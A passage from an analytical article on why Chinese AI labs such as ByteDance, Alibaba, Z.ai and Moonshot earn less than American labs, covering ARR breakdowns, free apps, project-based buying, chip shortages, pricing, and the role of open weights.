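
This split suits a cloud company. Small models bring in developers who can run them on a laptop or a single server, and few of those developers would have paid much. The full version of Qwen3.8-Max needs at least two servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, so the companies best able to run it are other hosting companies, which compete with Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba therefore loses more sales by publishing its largest models than by publishing small ones.

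### What makes up ByteDance's $4 billion

ByteDance's large-model business had an ARR of $4 billion, according to Caixin's *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026) and Li's *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (2026). The figure became public in late July, when ByteDance reorganized its AI business.

The most detailed breakdown is in ITBear's *豆包40亿美金ARR背后* (2026), an unsigned article on a news aggregator, so its figures are less reliable than the total. It says most of the revenue comes from businesses that buy access to models through ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine. ByteDance's video generator, Seedance, brought in more than 1 billion yuan in one month. If that month was typical, Seedance accounts for about 44% of the $4 billion. The Doubao app earns less than 1 million yuan a day, or about 1% of the total, mostly from shopping commissions. Other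 business sales would make up the remaining 55%, or roughly $2.2 billion.

Some of those sales may involve other labs' models. KrASIA's *Who leads China's AI cloud race?* explained in 2025 that Volcano Engine hosts many of these models and includes them when it claims to lead the market. Volcano Engine counts calls to models, whereas Alibaba counts revenue from everything it sells for AI, so both can claim first place.

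ITBear also reports that Volcano Engine processes more than 180 trillion tokens a day. If the entire $4 billion came from those tokens, ByteDance would earn about 6 cents per million, compared with an average of 25 cents per million for open-weight models on Vercel in August. ByteDance may charge very little, or the count may include tokens used by its own free apps. Either way, ByteDance earns very little per token even though it keeps its weights private.

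Volcano Engine raised its 2026 revenue target for model access from 10 billion to 15 billion yuan, according to ITBear. The new target is a little over half of the 27 billion yuan implied by the ARR. Both figures could be correct if sales grew quickly during the year, or if the ARR includes products that the target doesn't.

ByteDance is putting more effort into business customers. It is moving the product team of Lark, its workplace app, into the Doubao group and Lark's sales staff into Volcano Engine, according to *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, promised more resources for the enterprise market, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*.

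### Free apps and price wars

ITBear puts Doubao's computing costs at tens of millions of yuan a day, so the app earns back only a few percent of what it costs to run. ByteDance can treat the loss as the cost of keeping users, but a startup that wants to charge for its chatbot has to compete with a good free one.

In June, ByteDance tested whether people would pay for Doubao by adding three paid tiers alongside a free version. About 6.1 million users, or 1.8%, then left, most of them light users. Their departure is weak evidence that people won't pay, since ITBear doesn't report how many subscribed.

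A better indication is how little most Chinese apps earn. The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025) describes a ranking of the top 100 AI apps from private companies by ARR in August 2025. Four Chinese developers, including ByteDance, made the list, with a combined ARR of $447 million, or 1.23% of the total. But the ranking excluded publicly traded companies such as Alibaba, and it grouped revenue by the developer's location rather than the customers'. It therefore shows that Chinese developers earned little from apps, but this is only partly because of what Chinese customers will pay.

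Free business software has a longer history in China. In *Part II*, a newsletter based on conversations with people in the industry, aiproem argues that companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba give away workplace software as good as a newcomer's, so customers who are used to that see little reason to pay a monthly fee for AI. LeadLeo, a Chinese firm, makes a similar argument about habits formed during the mobile internet era in a commentary for The Bamboo Works. Both explanations are plausible, but neither source measures how much revenue companies lose this way.

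LeadLeo also thinks Chinese companies use AI for less valuable work. It says they mostly use it to answer customers' questions, write marketing copy and process documents, while foreign companies use it more for programming and professional analysis. An AI agent that saves a programmer an afternoon is worth much more to its user than one that answers a delivery question. If LeadLeo is right, Chinese AI sales should rise as agents spread, and Z.ai's growth from coding suggests this has begun.

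### Projects and private servers

According to LeadLeo, many Chinese organizations approve budgets project by project, which makes a one-off system easier to buy than a subscription. A supplier may receive a large payment for installing a model and then little until the next project.

Government customers can be difficult for other reasons. An AI founder in Shanghai told sinocities, in *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China*, that governments never pay on time and keep asking for more work. A former Alibaba engineer recalled officials scoffing at Alibaba's staff salaries. Alibaba seems to have found this work unattractive too, since it laid off most of its smart-city team several years ago. These accounts come from unnamed people the author met, so they are better evidence of why suppliers complain than of how common the problems are.

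Nearly everyone the author spoke to also said their companies banned putting private data into Chinese or American cloud AI systems. They preferred to run models on their own machines because they didn't trust cloud companies to protect the data or courts to enforce contracts. LeadLeo reports the same preference among banks, hospitals and government bodies.

Open weights may not be the only cause of Chinese labs' low revenue. A bank that refuses to use a cloud can't buy tokens from Z.ai, but it can download GLM. If Z.ai had kept GLM closed, the bank might have paid for a private copy or downloaded DeepSeek instead. Customers' distrust of the cloud may therefore be one reason Chinese labs publish weights, as well as a reason they earn little from them.

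Hwang reports that Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said companies that had planned to run open models on their own servers were gradually switching to cloud APIs. Zhang has an interest in telling investors this, but Z.ai's API revenue did rise almost thirtyfold in a year. Zhang also said Z.ai no longer needed open source to become known abroad, yet the company later published the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

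### Too few chips

Customers can't spend more on a model if the seller lacks the machines to run it. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for this reason in July. Larger companies have the same problem. Rhodium Group found that Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. Alibaba was less affected because it can produce its own chips and has better access to data centers abroad. More than 650 outside customers have used its Zhenwu chips through its cloud.

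aiproem heard that ByteDance bought up chips aggressively and even paid penalties to get computing power promised to others, which left the startups shorter. It also heard that ByteDance lacked the capacity to open its API to outside customers, but ByteDance has clearly been selling model access to businesses since. This is hearsay, and at least one other claim in the same article looks doubtful. aiproem was told that Tencent's cloud paid DeepSeek on the order of 1 billion yuan, about twice DeepSeek's reported revenue for the first seven months of 2026.

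Companies can cut prices even when chips are scarce if they subsidize use to win customers, or if they have plenty of old machines but few that run the newest models well. A free app also takes up computing power that could serve paying customers. ByteDance could presumably sell some of the computing power that Doubao uses each day, but it would have to give up some of the app's users.

A rough calculation suggests that chips are only part of the explanation. If the revenue gap matched the investment gap of a little under six to one, the Chinese companies in Rhodium Group's count would have an ARR of about $18 billion instead of $10.7 billion. The calculation ignores differences in chip quality and in how much computing goes to training, but low prices and reluctant customers may also explain part of the revenue gap.

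The shortage was easing by September. Rhodium Group reports more chips from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and shipments of Nvidia's H200 from August, but warns that political tensions could cut off access again.

### Are Chinese customers starting to pay more?

Price rises are the clearest sign of change. Z.ai raised its API prices three times in 2026 and DeepSeek raised its prices in August, and use of both companies' models kept growing. There are also fewer competitors. Global Neighbours describes how the "hundred-model war" of 2023 left only a handful of leading startups. Alibaba's AI-related revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters, and MiniMax's revenue from mainland China grew more than fivefold in a year.

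Alibaba's latest launch doesn't fit this pattern. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports that Alibaba cut the price of its best model. According to Stan, the average cost of a task on Alibaba's own test of office work fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. Customers would have to run 2.7 times as many of these tasks for Alibaba to earn the same revenue. They may do so, since cheaper agents are useful for more jobs, but the price cut shows that a company with its own chips and a profitable shopping business can still push prices down for everyone else.

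### What the comparison can show

Alibaba and ByteDance differ from the startups in too many ways for a revenue comparison to isolate the effect of open weights. ByteDance made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Unlike DeepSeek and Moonshot, it can give Doubao away, advertise it to hundreds of millions of people and wait years for a return. ByteDance also sells a lot of video generation, while Z.ai mainly sells a model that writes code. ByteDance's higher ARR could come from any of these differences.

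But the comparison does show that keeping a model closed isn't enough to earn American-scale revenue. ByteDance earns much less than OpenAI, and the gap can't be due to sales lost to other hosts, like those Z.ai lost on Flash, because no other host can run ByteDance's closed models without its permission.

Open weights may still cost the labs revenue. Seedance, which is closed, would bring in about $1.8 billion a year at 1 billion yuan a month, more than Z.ai's entire ARR in August. Hwang also mentions Kling, Kuaishou's closed video generator, as a profitable Chinese AI product. ByteDance and Kuaishou might earn much less if anyone could host these models. Chinese video generators may also face weaker American competition than language models do, which would let their makers charge more.

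Closing the weights of Qwen4-Max ensures that Alibaba receives the money from every sale of the model, but it hasn't let Alibaba charge more than labs whose models are open. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Z.ai charged almost the same for the open-weight GLM-5.2, and Moonshot charges more than twice as much for output from K3.1 Pro. Qwen4-Max is weaker at some tasks, scoring 48.5 on a test of command-line work on which Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.
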